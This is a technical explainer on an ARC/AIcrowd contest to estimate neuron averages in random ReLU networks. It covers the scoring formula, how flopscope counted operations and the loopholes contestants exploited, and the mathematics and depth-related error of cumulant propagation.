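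If an entry exceeds its budget on a network, crashes, or returns a table with the wrong shape or an infinite value, AIcrowd replaces the prediction with zeros and sets the compute factor to 1. On the warm-up networks, AIcrowd measured a raw error of about 0.83 for a prediction of all zeros. In theory, this error should be about 0.82, which is a neuron's squared average, or its mean square (near 1) minus its variance (near 0.18).

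One such failure makes an entry uncompetitive. In Phase 1 the error from predicting zeros should be even closer to 1, so failing on one of the 50 public networks would add almost 0.02 to the average, when competitive scores were below 0.000001.

### Why more samples do not improve the score

Suppose one run of the network costs c operations. An entry that samples N times then uses C = N × c, and its expected raw error is V/N. If it uses at least a tenth of the budget, its expected score is

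score = (V/N) × (N × c/B) = V × c/B

The number of samples cancels out, because ten times as many runs reduce the error to a tenth but also multiply the compute factor by ten.

In Phase 1, V was about 0.04 and the whole budget allowed 64,850 runs. Using all of them gives a raw error of 0.04/64,850, or 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a compute factor of 1, so the score is also 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. Using a tenth of them gives a raw error of 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ and a factor of 0.1, so the score is the same. Below a tenth, the factor stays at 0.1, so the score gets worse. With a hundredth of the budget, the raw error is 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the score is 6.2 × 10⁻⁶. The measured score for plain sampling was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a variance of 0.042.

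The same calculation gives about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ for the warm-up, where V was 0.18. For Phase 2, 504aldo puts plain sampling at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which implies a variance of about 0.08. The variance fell from roughly 0.18 at 8 layers to 0.08 at 16 and 0.04 at 32, so sampling was more accurate on the deeper networks, even though depth makes them harder to calculate.

According to the formula, a sampler can improve its score only by lowering V or c, and halving either one halves the score. Some contestants tried to lower V by choosing inputs so that the errors cancelled more than they would by chance. Others tried to lower c by reducing the compute each run used, or the compute counted for it.

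A calculation from the weights avoids this because its error doesn't follow the V/N law. The example program that 504aldo submitted uses covariance propagation, which carries forward the average of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. It used 2.35 per cent of the budget, which would have been enough for about 1,540 samples, with an expected raw error of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Covariance propagation's error was 13 times smaller, and its score was a third of plain sampling's.

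Using more computation improves the score if it reduces the error by a larger factor than it raises the compute factor. One of 504aldo's later entries used 25.3 per cent of the budget, which raised the compute factor from 0.1 to 0.253. But its raw error was 2.13 × 10⁻⁸, about 185 times smaller than that of covariance propagation, so the score improved 73-fold. Sampling would need about 3.8 million runs, or 57 times the whole budget, to reach the same raw error. 504aldo rejected a further refinement that lowered the error by 2.5 per cent but used 5.9 per cent more computation, because it would have made the score about 3 per cent worse.

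The lower limit puts methods that use very little computation at a disadvantage. On the warm-up networks, covariance propagation took about 404 million operations, the same number as 385 runs, and had a raw error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Sampling with 385 runs has an expected error nearly 13 times as large. Yet covariance propagation's score was 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, worse than the 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ expected from plain sampling. It used less than one per cent of the budget, and the scoring formula gives no further credit for using less than ten per cent. A method can therefore beat sampling at equal computation, the comparison relevant to ARC's principle, and still rank below it on the leaderboard.

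### What flopscope counts

The organisers measure computation by counting operations, not by timing the program. The Alignment Research Center wanted contestants to work on algorithms, and timing would have rewarded those who wrote the fastest low-level code.

AIcrowd's library flopscope counts the operations a program uses. It offers the same functions as NumPy, the standard Python library for calculations with arrays of numbers, and works out the number of operations for each call from the sizes of the arrays. Multiplying a list of 1,024 numbers by a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix counts as about two million operations, however fast the machine is. AIcrowd counts fewer operations for symmetric matrices, such as covariance matrices, because nearly half of their numbers are repeats.

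An operation count only approximates the real work. Under the early counting rules listed in AIcrowd's *Flopscope Primer*, an exponential counted as one operation per number, the same as an addition, although processors take much longer to compute an exponential.

The budget covers only the computation an entry does during grading. Contestants could use as much computation as they liked beforehand, for example to train a small network on sampled averages, and include the results in their submission. AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!* allowed up to 50 megabytes of files per entry and did not count loading them against the budget. AIcrowd said it could not track computation done in advance. It also warned that a purely learned estimator was less likely to win the prize for algorithmic ideas than a more theoretical one.

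### Paying for time outside flopscope

Flopscope can count only the work that goes through it. The rules of Phase 1 also let an entry use other libraries, programming languages and compiled programs. AIcrowd charged for this work by time. It measured how long an entry ran and subtracted both the time that flopscope spent calculating and flopscope's own overhead. What remained was the residual time, R. With F for the operations that flopscope counted, the computation charged was

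C = F + λ × R, with λ = 10¹¹ operations per second

In Phase 1, one second of residual time therefore cost 37 per cent of the budget, and 2.72 seconds cost all of it.

AIcrowd meant this rate to be unfavourable, so that contestants would do their serious arithmetic in flopscope, but it was too low. In a reply to the Phase 1 update, a contestant estimated that a single modern processor core can do between 1.5 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second on large matrix products. At that speed, work outside flopscope counted for little more than half as much as the same work inside it. The grading machine created a bigger gap because it gave each entry 16 virtual processors. One second of residual time could include the work of many cores, but AIcrowd counted it as the work of one.

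Since plain sampling scores V × c/B, a contestant who used half as much of the budget per run would halve their score without any new idea about the network. AIcrowd found that some contestants were doing this by running efficient samplers outside flopscope. It also checked a random selection of submissions and found that the vast majority were unaffected.

The problem mostly affected submissions near the top of the leaderboard. In *Recommendation*, a forum post proposing new rules, contestants reported that flopscope had counted less than a thousandth of the computation charged to some top submissions, and that the rest was residual time. They also found that identical files received quite different scores on different occasions, because the score depended partly on run time, which varies with how busy the grading machines are.

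AIcrowd responded by restricting contestants' own code to one physical core and giving flopscope seven. One contestant estimated that this changed the top scores by about a factor of six. It did not remove the incentive to compute outside flopscope, and some entries still did nearly all of their charged computation there.

### The repricing in July

Flopscope also miscounted some operations. According to AIcrowd's *Changelog*, an early version failed to count some of the work of generating random numbers. In the warm-up, a preliminary test wrongly rejected some entries because it used a budget of 10¹⁰ operations instead of 6.8 × 10¹⁰. A contestant also noticed that the same code drew a much larger time penalty than it had the day before, after an internal change to how AIcrowd divided up run time. Contestants reported the last two problems in AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, and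 AIcrowd regraded the affected entries.

The largest correction concerned numerical precision. Computers usually store a decimal number in either 32 or 64 bits. The 64-bit form keeps more digits but takes more work to calculate with. Flopscope originally counted operations on both forms the same. It also undercounted operations on complex numbers, each of which consists of two ordinary numbers. Contestants pointed out that entries could exploit this to do more arithmetic than Flopscope counted, and one said openly that two of their recent scores came from accounting tricks. For part of Phase 1, other contestants couldn't tell which of the leading scores depended on such tricks.

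On 24 July, AIcrowd introduced new rules for counting operations. A 64-bit multiplication now counts as two operations and a 32-bit multiplication as one. The count for complex arithmetic depends on the ordinary operations it involves.

AIcrowd also began to count data movement against the budget. At the start of Phase 1 it had not done so, on the principle that the budget should cover calculating with numbers and not rearranging them. But some entries did real computation by rearranging numbers. Copying now counts as one operation for each number written, and sorting or looking up values counts as four.

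The new way of counting compute changed scores without changing any predictions. NumPy uses 64-bit numbers by default, so contestants who had kept that default saw their counted compute roughly double. *Phase 1 write-up* describes an entry whose compute factor rose from 0.169 to 0.300 and whose score rose from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶. Switching to 32-bit numbers avoided the increase. The contestants who made that entry resubmitted their sampling entry with 32-bit numbers and scored 3.07 × 10⁻⁷, slightly better than its 3.17 × 10⁻⁷ under the old rules, with the same raw error. 504aldo later found that 64-bit arithmetic made no measurable difference to the accuracy of their Phase 2 method either.

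AIcrowd left one known discount in place because flopscope cannot distinguish the discounted work from ordinary arithmetic. AIcrowd said that when ARC checked the entries in line for prizes, it would decide whether anyone had used the discount mainly to draw extra samples.

### The ban in Phase 2

*Recommendation* described three possible remedies for the residual-time problem. AIcrowd could limit the residual time an entry could use, count that time more heavily, or stop counting it and require all computation to go through flopscope. The contestants who wrote the post had doubts about the first two. A limit would still allow a little hidden computation. A heavier weighting could not suit every kind of work, because a processor performs some operations about a hundred times faster than others, and scores would still depend on the hardware. Only the third remedy would make the score depend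 solely on the algorithm, but it would remove a freedom that the rules had expressly granted.

The Phase 2 rules were close to the third option. AIcrowd set λ to zero, so the computation counted was C = F, and banned all calculation outside flopscope. An entry could still use ordinary Python to decide which flopscope function to call next, and load tables and trained weights from files. It could not include NumPy or any compiled code, or run several tasks in parallel. AIcrowd argued that comparing accuracy at a fixed amount of computation makes sense only if everyone's computation is counted in the same way. Contestants whose Phase 1 programs relied on outside code had to rewrite them.

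AIcrowd also kept a limit of 0.4 seconds per network on residual time. An entry that exceeded it received the all-zero prediction. AIcrowd stressed that this time was for bookkeeping, not extra computation, and said it could disqualify an entry for doing real arithmetic in that time, even within the limit.

Under the new rules, a calculation counted as the same amount of computation on every machine, but skill in low-level programming still mattered. 504aldo's programs needed between 0.25 and 0.34 seconds of the 0.4 allowed, mostly because they repeatedly allocated memory for new results. Reusing the same memory cut the residual time of one version from 0.33 to 0.17 seconds. This left enough time for a method of multiplying matrices that takes fewer operations but more steps, which reduced the computation that flopscope counted. 504aldo estimated that similar changes could save up to another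 4 per cent of the computation, but could not make them without exceeding the time limit.

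## How cumulant propagation works

The contest was meant to improve cumulant propagation, the algorithm Wu and colleagues used to beat sampling on shallow networks. ARC had introduced the idea in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, and in the same year Fischer and co-authors explained how to apply it to MLPs, although they implemented only the version that stops at covariances. ARC says that several details of the 2026 algorithm are new and that its accuracy depends on them.

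The algorithm calculates a statistical description of each layer's values from the description of the previous layer's, without ever running the network on an input. Let h be the values that leave a layer and z = Wh the weighted sums that the next layer forms from them. Going from h to z takes only multiplication and addition, so the algorithm can calculate the description of z exactly, but it has to approximate the description of ReLU(z). *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls methods of this kind deduction–projection estimators, because they alternate between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the description from growing exponentially.

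The number K sets how detailed the description is. With K = 1, it consists mainly of averages. K = 2 adds the covariance of every pair of neurons, K = 3 adds third cumulants, and K = 4 adds fourth cumulants.

### Mean propagation

The averages of z follow exactly from those of h, with one multiplication by W. For the variances, mean propagation treats the neurons of a layer as independent, which gives

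Var(z_i) = Σ_j W_ij² Var(h_j)

It then treats each z_i as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under that assumption the average output of the neuron is

average of ReLU(z) = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

Here φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. When μ is 0, the formula reduces to σ/√(2π), the exact result for a first-layer neuron. When σ is 1 and μ is 3, the neuron is almost always on, so ReLU changes almost nothing and the average is 3.0004. If μ is −3 instead, the neuron is almost always off and the average is 0.0004.

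The next layer also needs the variance of the output. The average of the squared output is

average of ReLU(z)² = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ)

and subtracting the square of the average output from this gives the variance.

In the K = 1 algorithm of Wu and colleagues, all the neurons in a layer share one averaged variance. The starter kit's version, which AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* describes, keeps a separate variance for each neuron and is somewhat more accurate. This version takes about 2.7 million operations on a warm-up network, about as many as running the network two or three times.

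The weak point is the assumption of independence, which leaves out a term W_ij W_ik Cov(h_j, h_k) in the variance of z_i for every pair of different neurons j and k. These terms have random signs and mostly cancel, but their sum is still on the order of 1/√n of the variance, or about 6% at width n = 256.

### Covariance propagation

With K = 2, the algorithm keeps the whole covariance matrix. If C is the covariance matrix of h, then the covariance matrix of z is exactly W C Wᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Computing this takes two multiplications of n-by-n matrices per layer, so the number of operations per layer grows as n³ instead of n².

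The one-neuron formulas again give the mean and variance of each output, now with the correct variance going in. For two different neurons i and j, the algorithm uses

Cov(ReLU(z_i), ReLU(z_j)) ≈ Φ(μ_i/σ_i) Φ(μ_j/σ_j) Cov(z_i, z_j)

The factor Φ(μ/σ) is the fraction of inputs for which a neuron is on. A small change in z passes through unchanged when the neuron is on and has no effect when it is off. Two neurons that are each on for half of inputs therefore keep about a quarter of their covariance.

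This is only the first term of a series, which Wu and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Wright and co-authors. If z_i and z_j are jointly normal with covariance c, then

Cov(ReLU(z_i), ReLU(z_j)) = a₁a₁′c + a₂a₂′c²/2! + a₃a₃′c³/3! + …

where a_k belongs to neuron i and a_k′ to neuron j. Each a_k is the k-th derivative of the neuron's average output with respect to μ, so a₁ = Φ(μ/σ) and a₂ = φ(μ/σ)/σ.

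Take two neurons with mean 0 and variance 1. The series begins c/4 + c²/(4π). In the first layer of a network of width 256, a typical covariance between two such neurons is about 1/√256 = 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second 0.0003, so leaving out the second causes an error of two per cent. In a wider network, c and the error are both smaller. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so c = 1 at any width, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. The algorithm therefore calculates variances with the exact one-neuron formula and uses the shortcut only for pairs of different neurons. Some other researchers calculate the covariances of different neurons exactly too, but according to Wu and colleagues this would make very little difference in wide random networks.

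### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

Covariance propagation still treats the weighted sums as normal. In the two-neuron example from the beginning, a neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are independent rectified standard normal variables (with negative values replaced by zero). The true average is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, but covariance propagation gives 0.329. It uses the correct mean (0) and standard deviation (0.826) for h₁ − h₂, so the whole error comes from treating the distribution as normal.

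For a quarter of all inputs, both neurons are off and the difference is exactly zero, which creates a spike that a normal distribution doesn't have. To reach the same variance as a normal distribution, the rest of the values have to spread further out, so the difference has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

The third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, doesn't capture this because the distribution of h₁ − h₂ is symmetric. Swapping the two neurons flips the sign of h₁ − h₂ without changing any probabilities, so all its odd cumulants are zero. The first cumulant that differs from a bell curve's is the fourth. For one rectified standard normal variable it is 0.280. Fourth cumulants of independent variables add, and the minus sign disappears when raised to an even power, so for h₁ − h₂ it is 0.559.

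### Correcting the average with Hermite polynomials

Turning the fourth cumulant into a correction requires a form of ReLU that works well with cumulants, and polynomials do. Wu and colleagues expand ReLU in Hermite polynomials, the first four of which, after the constant 1, are

He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1, He₃(t) = t³ − 3t, He₄(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3

With t = (z − μ)/σ, the expansion is

ReLU(z) = a₀ + a₁σ He₁(t) + a₂σ² He₂(t)/2! + a₃σ³ He₃(t)/3! + a₄σ⁴ He₄(t)/4! + …

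where a₀ is the average from the one-neuron formula and the other coefficients are its derivatives, as before. If z is normal, every polynomial after the constant averages to zero, which leaves a₀. If z isn't normal but has the same mean and variance, He₁ and He₂ still average to zero. He₃, however, averages to κ₃/σ³ and He₄ to κ₄/σ⁴, where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z. Therefore

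average of ReLU(z) = a₀ + a₃κ₃/6 + a₄κ₄/24 + …

with a₃ = −(μ/σ) φ(μ/σ)/σ² and a₄ = ((μ/σ)² − 1) φ(μ/σ)/σ³.

In the example μ is 0, so a₄ is −0.399/0.826³, or −0.709. The correction is −0.709 × 0.559/24 = −0.017, which lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313. This closes about a third of the gap, so the series works poorly with two inputs. The rest of the gap depends on finer features of the distribution, which only the sixth and higher even cumulants reflect.

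Whenever a neuron's mean is small compared with its standard deviation, a₄ is negative, so heavier tails mean a lower average than covariance propagation predicts. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) found an error in the same direction in the contest's deep networks, where covariance propagation overestimates the final averages.

### Why the gap shrinks with width

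Suppose the neuron takes in 128 independent pairs like this one (256 inputs), with every weight divided by √128 to keep the variance the same. Each pair's fourth cumulant is then divided by 128², so the sum over all 128 pairs is 1/128 of the original value. The correction falls from 5 per cent of the estimate to 0.04 per cent. The sixth cumulant falls by a factor of 128², so the fourth now accounts for nearly the whole gap. With 1,024 inputs, the correction is about 0.01 per cent. These figures roughly triple if the weights are normally distributed, because some weights are then much larger than others.

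With random weights, the third cumulants no longer vanish. A neuron's third cumulant is a sum of n terms, each containing the cube of a weight. Weights are about 1/√n in size, so each term is about n^(−3/2). The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is only about √n times the size of one term, which is 1/n. The fourth cumulant is a sum of n terms containing fourth powers of the weights, each about 1/n². Fourth powers are never negative, so these terms don't cancel, and their sum is also about 1/n.

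Joint cumulants of different neurons follow a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues show how large each kind typically is in a network of fixed depth:

| Cumulant of the weighted sums | Typical size at width n |
|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | about 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 1/√n |
| Third cumulants | 1/n |
| Fourth cumulants in which each neuron appears an even number of times | 1/n |
| Other fourth cumulants | 1/n^1.5 |

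In general, a cumulant of order r has a mean square of about n^(2−r) if every neuron in it appears an even number of times, and n^(1−r) otherwise. A method can therefore leave out high-order cumulants with an error of known size, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

### Joint cumulants and sums over groupings

To use third cumulants, the algorithm has to calculate them for every layer, including those of three different neurons. A joint cumulant is the part of an average product that lower-order cumulants don't explain. For three variables the definition is

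E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

with one term for each way of dividing the three variables into groups. The cumulant of a single variable is its mean, and that of two variables is their covariance. For normal variables with mean zero, only groups of two survive, and the average of a product is a sum over all ways of pairing up the factors. Statisticians call this Isserlis's theorem and physicists call it Wick's theorem.

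Multiplication by the weight matrix is again exact:

κ(z_a, z_b, z_c) = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k W_ai W_bj W_ck κ(h_i, h_j, h_k)

For the ReLU step, Wu and colleagues generalise the sum over pairings. Each neuron involved has a Hermite expansion, and a neuron that contributes its k-th term can be drawn with k dots. The sum runs over the ways of sorting all the dots into groups. Each term is the product of every neuron's a_k/k! and, for each group, the joint cumulant of the neurons whose dots it contains. The groups must link all the neurons together, because a cumulant measures only what the neurons have in common. No group may be a single dot or two dots from the same neuron, because the coefficients a_k already account for each neuron's mean and variance.

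The covariance series is the simplest example. If z_i and z_j are jointly normal, only groups of two remain, and each must link a dot of one neuron to a dot of the other. Both neurons must therefore have the same number of dots, k, and there are k! ways to match them. Dividing by k! once for each neuron leaves 1/k!, as in the series above.

For three different neurons, the leading terms are

κ(h₁,h₂,h₃) ≈ a₁a₁a₁ κ(z₁,z₂,z₃) + a₁a₂a₁ c₁₂c₂₃ + two similar terms

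where the three coefficients belong to neurons 1, 2 and 3 in that order and c₁₂ is the covariance of z₁ and z₂. The two similar terms put neuron 1 or neuron 3 in the middle of the chain. The first term carries over a third cumulant that was already there. The others create new ones from covariances, and do so even if z₁, z₂ and z₃ are exactly normal. In a wide network they are about as large as the first term, because a product of two covariances has a typical size of 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. So ReLU makes new departures from normality at every layer, and the next weight matrix passes them on.

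With K = 3, the third cumulants also make the description after the ReLU more accurate by correcting the covariances and, through the a₃ term, each average.

### Two details that the accuracy depends on

Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need separate treatment, for the same reason as variances: the terms that the algorithm would like to drop don't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the square of an output as a quantity in its own right, with its own Hermite expansion. For instance,

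κ(h_i, h_i, h_j) = Cov(h_i², h_j) − 2 E[h_i] Cov(h_i, h_j)

and the right-hand side involves only two different neurons. They call cumulants of such powers power cumulants.

When K is odd, the algorithm also needs some information about the cumulants of order K + 1. With K = 3, the target is a mean squared error of about 1/n³, but fourth cumulants in which the neurons appear in pairs have a mean square of 1/n², too large to leave out. The algorithm tracks only their sum, which is κ(h_i, h_i, h_j, h_j) added up over all i and j. This sum reflects how much the overall size of the layer's values varies from one input to the next. An input that makes all the values large tends to make every weighted sum in the next layer large, whether positive or negative, which gives all of them heavier tails. Because the next weight matrix is random, it spreads this effect almost evenly over the neurons, so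 the algorithm can work out each neuron's share from the total. Similarly, the K = 1 algorithm tracks the total of the variances.

Wu and colleagues tested a version without either detail. Its error stopped falling as the width increased, and it could no longer compete with sampling.

### Avoiding the cube of third cumulants

The third cumulants of a layer of width n form an n-by-n-by-n cube, which has 16.8 million entries at width 256 and more than a billion at width 1,024. Multiplying the cube by the weight matrix along one of its sides takes about 2n⁴ operations. At width 1,024 that is 2.2 trillion, as much as the Phase 2 budget for all 16 layers. Symmetry reduces the work, since κ(h₁,h₂,h₃) and κ(h₃,h₁,h₂) are the same number, but the number of operations still grows as n⁴.

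The factorised version of the algorithm never builds the cube. It stores three tables P, Q and R, each with n rows and J columns, such that

κ(h_a, h_b, h_c) = Σ_j P_aj Q_bj R_cj, averaged over the six orders of a, b and c

To multiply the cube by W along all three sides, the algorithm only has to replace P, Q and R with WP, WQ and WR, which takes about 2n²J operations for each table. If J is a small multiple of n, the number of operations grows in proportion to n³, as it does for covariance propagation.

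Third cumulants can be stored in such tables because both the new terms and the old ones can be factorised. A new term such as a₁a₂a₁ c₁₂c₂₃ consists of two covariances joined at the middle neuron, so it can be written using ordinary n-by-n matrices. The old third cumulants are already factorised from the previous layer, and passing them through the ReLU only multiplies each row of the tables by a coefficient. The algorithm adds new terms to old ones by placing the new columns beside the existing ones.

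The factorised algorithm gives the same result as the unfactorised one, but each layer adds 6n columns to its tables. After ℓ layers there are 6nℓ columns, so the computation for a layer is proportional to its depth in the network. The total over all L layers therefore grows with L², rather than with L as in the unfactorised algorithm. For K = 4 and above, a similar factorisation into pairs of smaller tables also reduces the computation by a factor of n.

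The table shows the largest term in Wu and colleagues' operation count for ReLU networks and how the mean squared error depends on width.

| K | Error | Operations, unfactorised | Operations, factorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 4n²L | no separate version |
| 2 | 1/n² | 7n³L | no separate version |
| 3 | 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

Factorisation reduces compute only if the network is wide enough for its depth. With the next-largest terms included, the two versions for K = 3 need the same amount of compute at about 27 layers when the width is 256. The factorised version would therefore have needed more compute in the 32-layer networks of Phase 1.

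By these counts, the published algorithm for factorised propagation with K = 3 takes about 37 billion operations on a warm-up network, or 55 per cent of the contest's budget. It takes about twice the budget on a Phase 1 network and about four times the budget on a Phase 2 network. These comparisons are rough because flopscope counts operations differently. For AIcrowd's covariance propagation on a warm-up network, flopscope counts 404 million operations, while the formula in the table gives 940 million. Even so, contestants who wanted to use third cumulants in Phase 2 needed a method that took fewer operations.

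Wu and colleagues also describe an augmented version, which keeps the parts of the next order that take little compute to track. It lowers the error by a constant factor without changing how the error depends on width.

### What Wu and colleagues proved

The main theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, normally distributed weights of variance 2/n, and a polynomial activation in place of ReLU. The target mean squared error, averaged over the random weights, is ε². As the width n grows, the unfactorised algorithm reaches an error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes the same order of time, since it needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each. If ε² is at most of order 1/n, the factorised algorithm takes only time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of order n. For both algorithms, ε can shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, because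 otherwise K would have to grow without limit.

The algorithm chooses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is at most ε². For a squared error of exactly 1/n³, sampling needs n³ runs, or about n⁵ operations. The factorised algorithm with K = 3 needs about n³ operations, a factor of n² fewer. The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K must be a whole number. A squared error just below 1/n² already requires K = 3 and about n³ operations, while sampling needs about n⁴.

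The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It first establishes how large the true cumulants are, then shows that the terms the algorithm drops are small enough, and finally shows that the next layer magnifies the errors by at most a constant factor. The constants may depend on the depth in any way, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a network of any particular width.

The theorem doesn't apply to the contest's networks because ReLU isn't a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe it can be extended, but say this would require two more proofs. The first is that cumulants shrink with width in ReLU networks as they do in polynomial ones. The second is that cutting off the Hermite series leaves an error no larger than the terms it drops. The second proof is harder, partly because the coefficients for ReLU grow without bound as a neuron's variance approaches zero.

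The series has finitely many terms for a polynomial but infinitely many for ReLU. Wu and colleagues don't expect the ReLU series to converge at any fixed width, but they do expect a fixed number of terms to become more accurate as the width grows. This is weaker than convergence, so a higher K could make the estimate worse in a given network.

### The experiments

The evidence for ReLU networks is therefore experimental. Wu and colleagues tested widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4 and five random networks for each combination. They computed the reference values from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples and divided every mean squared error by V, the variance of a single run, so sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N.

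In networks with four hidden layers, the error fell as 1/n^K once the width n was large enough, which matches the theory. In narrow networks, a higher K often made the estimate worse. For some narrow, deep networks, the error was more than ten times V, so a single random run would have given a better estimate.

At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the depth of the warm-up networks, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling beat plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

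Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU defined as zΦ(z), and with tanh, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Both gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on the sharp corner in ReLU. For tanh, they had to add a random constant to each weighted sum because every average output would otherwise be zero by symmetry.

The test on rare events replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if z is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. It compared K = 3 propagation, which was given as much computation as 5,695 runs, with plain sampling and two hybrids. One hybrid used sampled runs to estimate the mean and variance of z, then calculated the probability from a bell curve. The other also estimated the third cumulant of z from samples and used it to correct the result. For probabilities below 1/5,695,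 the second hybrid beat the first, and full propagation beat both. This showed that third cumulants were useful for rare events and that calculating them from the weights was more accurate than sampling them. The advantage lasted until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Far below that, no method did much better than answering zero.

The experiment in which one network learned to imitate another was much smaller. The student had a width of 8 and the random network it imitated had a width of 16, both with four hidden layers. The experiment used covariance propagation to make the estimates. Ordinary training on 36 random inputs per step took about the same computation and was slightly more efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. Sampling errors also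 differ from step to step and partly cancel, whereas a calculation can err in the same direction each time.

All these comparisons count operations. When measured by running time on a graphics processor, propagation still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse than the operation counts suggest and often lost. Most of the running time went on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had written in plain, unoptimised Python. They expect better code to remove most of the difference.

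### The dependence on depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error divided by V is at most

c_K (L/n)^K

where c_K is a constant that depends only on K. They have a rough argument for this but no proof. In their measurements at width 256, the error grew roughly as L^K once there were many layers. Sampling's error, on the same scale, is 1/N at any depth.

The contest provides a further check for K = 2. On the 8-layer warm-up networks, AIcrowd's covariance propagation had an error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.00021 after division by the variance of 0.18. In Phase 2, L/n was halved from 1/32 to 1/64, so the conjectured formula predicts a quarter of the normalized error, or 0.000051. Multiplying by the Phase 2 variance of about 0.08 gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. This is close to the error of 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ in 504aldo's Phase 2 test, though one comparison between two network shapes can't establish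 the formula.

If the formula is right, the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n. Raising K by one multiplies the error by L/n and by the ratio of the new constant to the old one. In Phase 2, L/n is 1/64, so a higher order is worthwhile even if its constant is many times larger. In Phase 1, L/n was 1/8, so a constant eight times larger would have cancelled the gain. Wu and colleagues believe that some calculation from the weights can, like sampling, keep the error from growing with depth, but they have not found one.

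## Why the calculation loses accuracy in deep networks

Phase 1 was the hardest round for cumulant propagation, because its networks had 32 layers but only 256 neurons per layer. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, ran ARC's code for covariance propagation (K = 2) on 40 of these networks and found an average raw error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling with the whole budget reaches about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times lower. Covariance propagation uses less than one per cent of the budget, but the method can use the rest only by raising K.

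Raising K helps much less in a deep network than in a shallow one. The contestant hyojun_kwon (2026), in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, ran ARC's algorithm with K = 3 at width 256 and several depths, and measured a raw final-layer error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with four layers and 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 32. Henry (jamesrahenry) gives more of these measurements in *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of contestants' write-ups. The error grew 3.1-fold from 4 layers to 8, 7.9-fold from 8 to 16, and 11.8-fold from 16 to 32. K = 3 was 46 times better than another method at depth 4, but only 1.3 times better at depth 32. The census doesn't name the other method, but the numbers fit covariance propagation. K = 4 ran out of memory at 16 layers with 61.5 gigabytes, and at 32 layers with 122.

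The figure of 1.3 may be too pessimistic. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo tested K = 3 on 30 other networks of the same shape, and the results imply a raw error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. That is a fifth of Henry's figure for covariance propagation, though on different networks. Even a fivefold improvement is small for the compute used, since K = 3 takes about 37 per cent of the budget.

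### How errors in the averages build up

To find the source of the error, several contestants ran oracle tests. They replaced one quantity inside the calculation by its true value, measured beforehand with a very large number of sampled runs, and left everything else alone. Henry did this at every layer:

| Quantity set to its true value | Raw error at layer 32 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Averages | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
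| Variances | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whole covariance matrix | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Averages and whole covariance matrix | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Nearly all the error comes from the averages. Another contestant, amalgonim, found the same. The error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ with true averages and calculated variances, and 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ with calculated averages and true variances.

Suppose the calculated averages of one layer contain small errors. The next weight matrix doubles the mean square of these errors, as it does for the values themselves. In a deep layer, about half of the neurons are on for nearly every input and pass their error on in full. The other half are nearly always off, so their average output stays close to zero whatever the error. This halves the mean square, which roughly cancels the doubling. hyojun_kwon describes the process as a feedback loop with a gain of about 1. An error from layer 10 is still present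 at layer 32, along with the errors added by all the layers in between.

trim_qewas (2026), in *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class*, measured how the neurons settle into being on or off. In the first layer, every neuron switches as the input varies. In the last, only 31 per cent do, and the mean of a typical weighted sum is 3.3 standard deviations away from zero. The outputs for different inputs become more and more alike with depth, which is also why V falls. A ReLU that rarely switches is almost linear, so in the late layers the shape of the distribution matters little and the mean matters a great deal.

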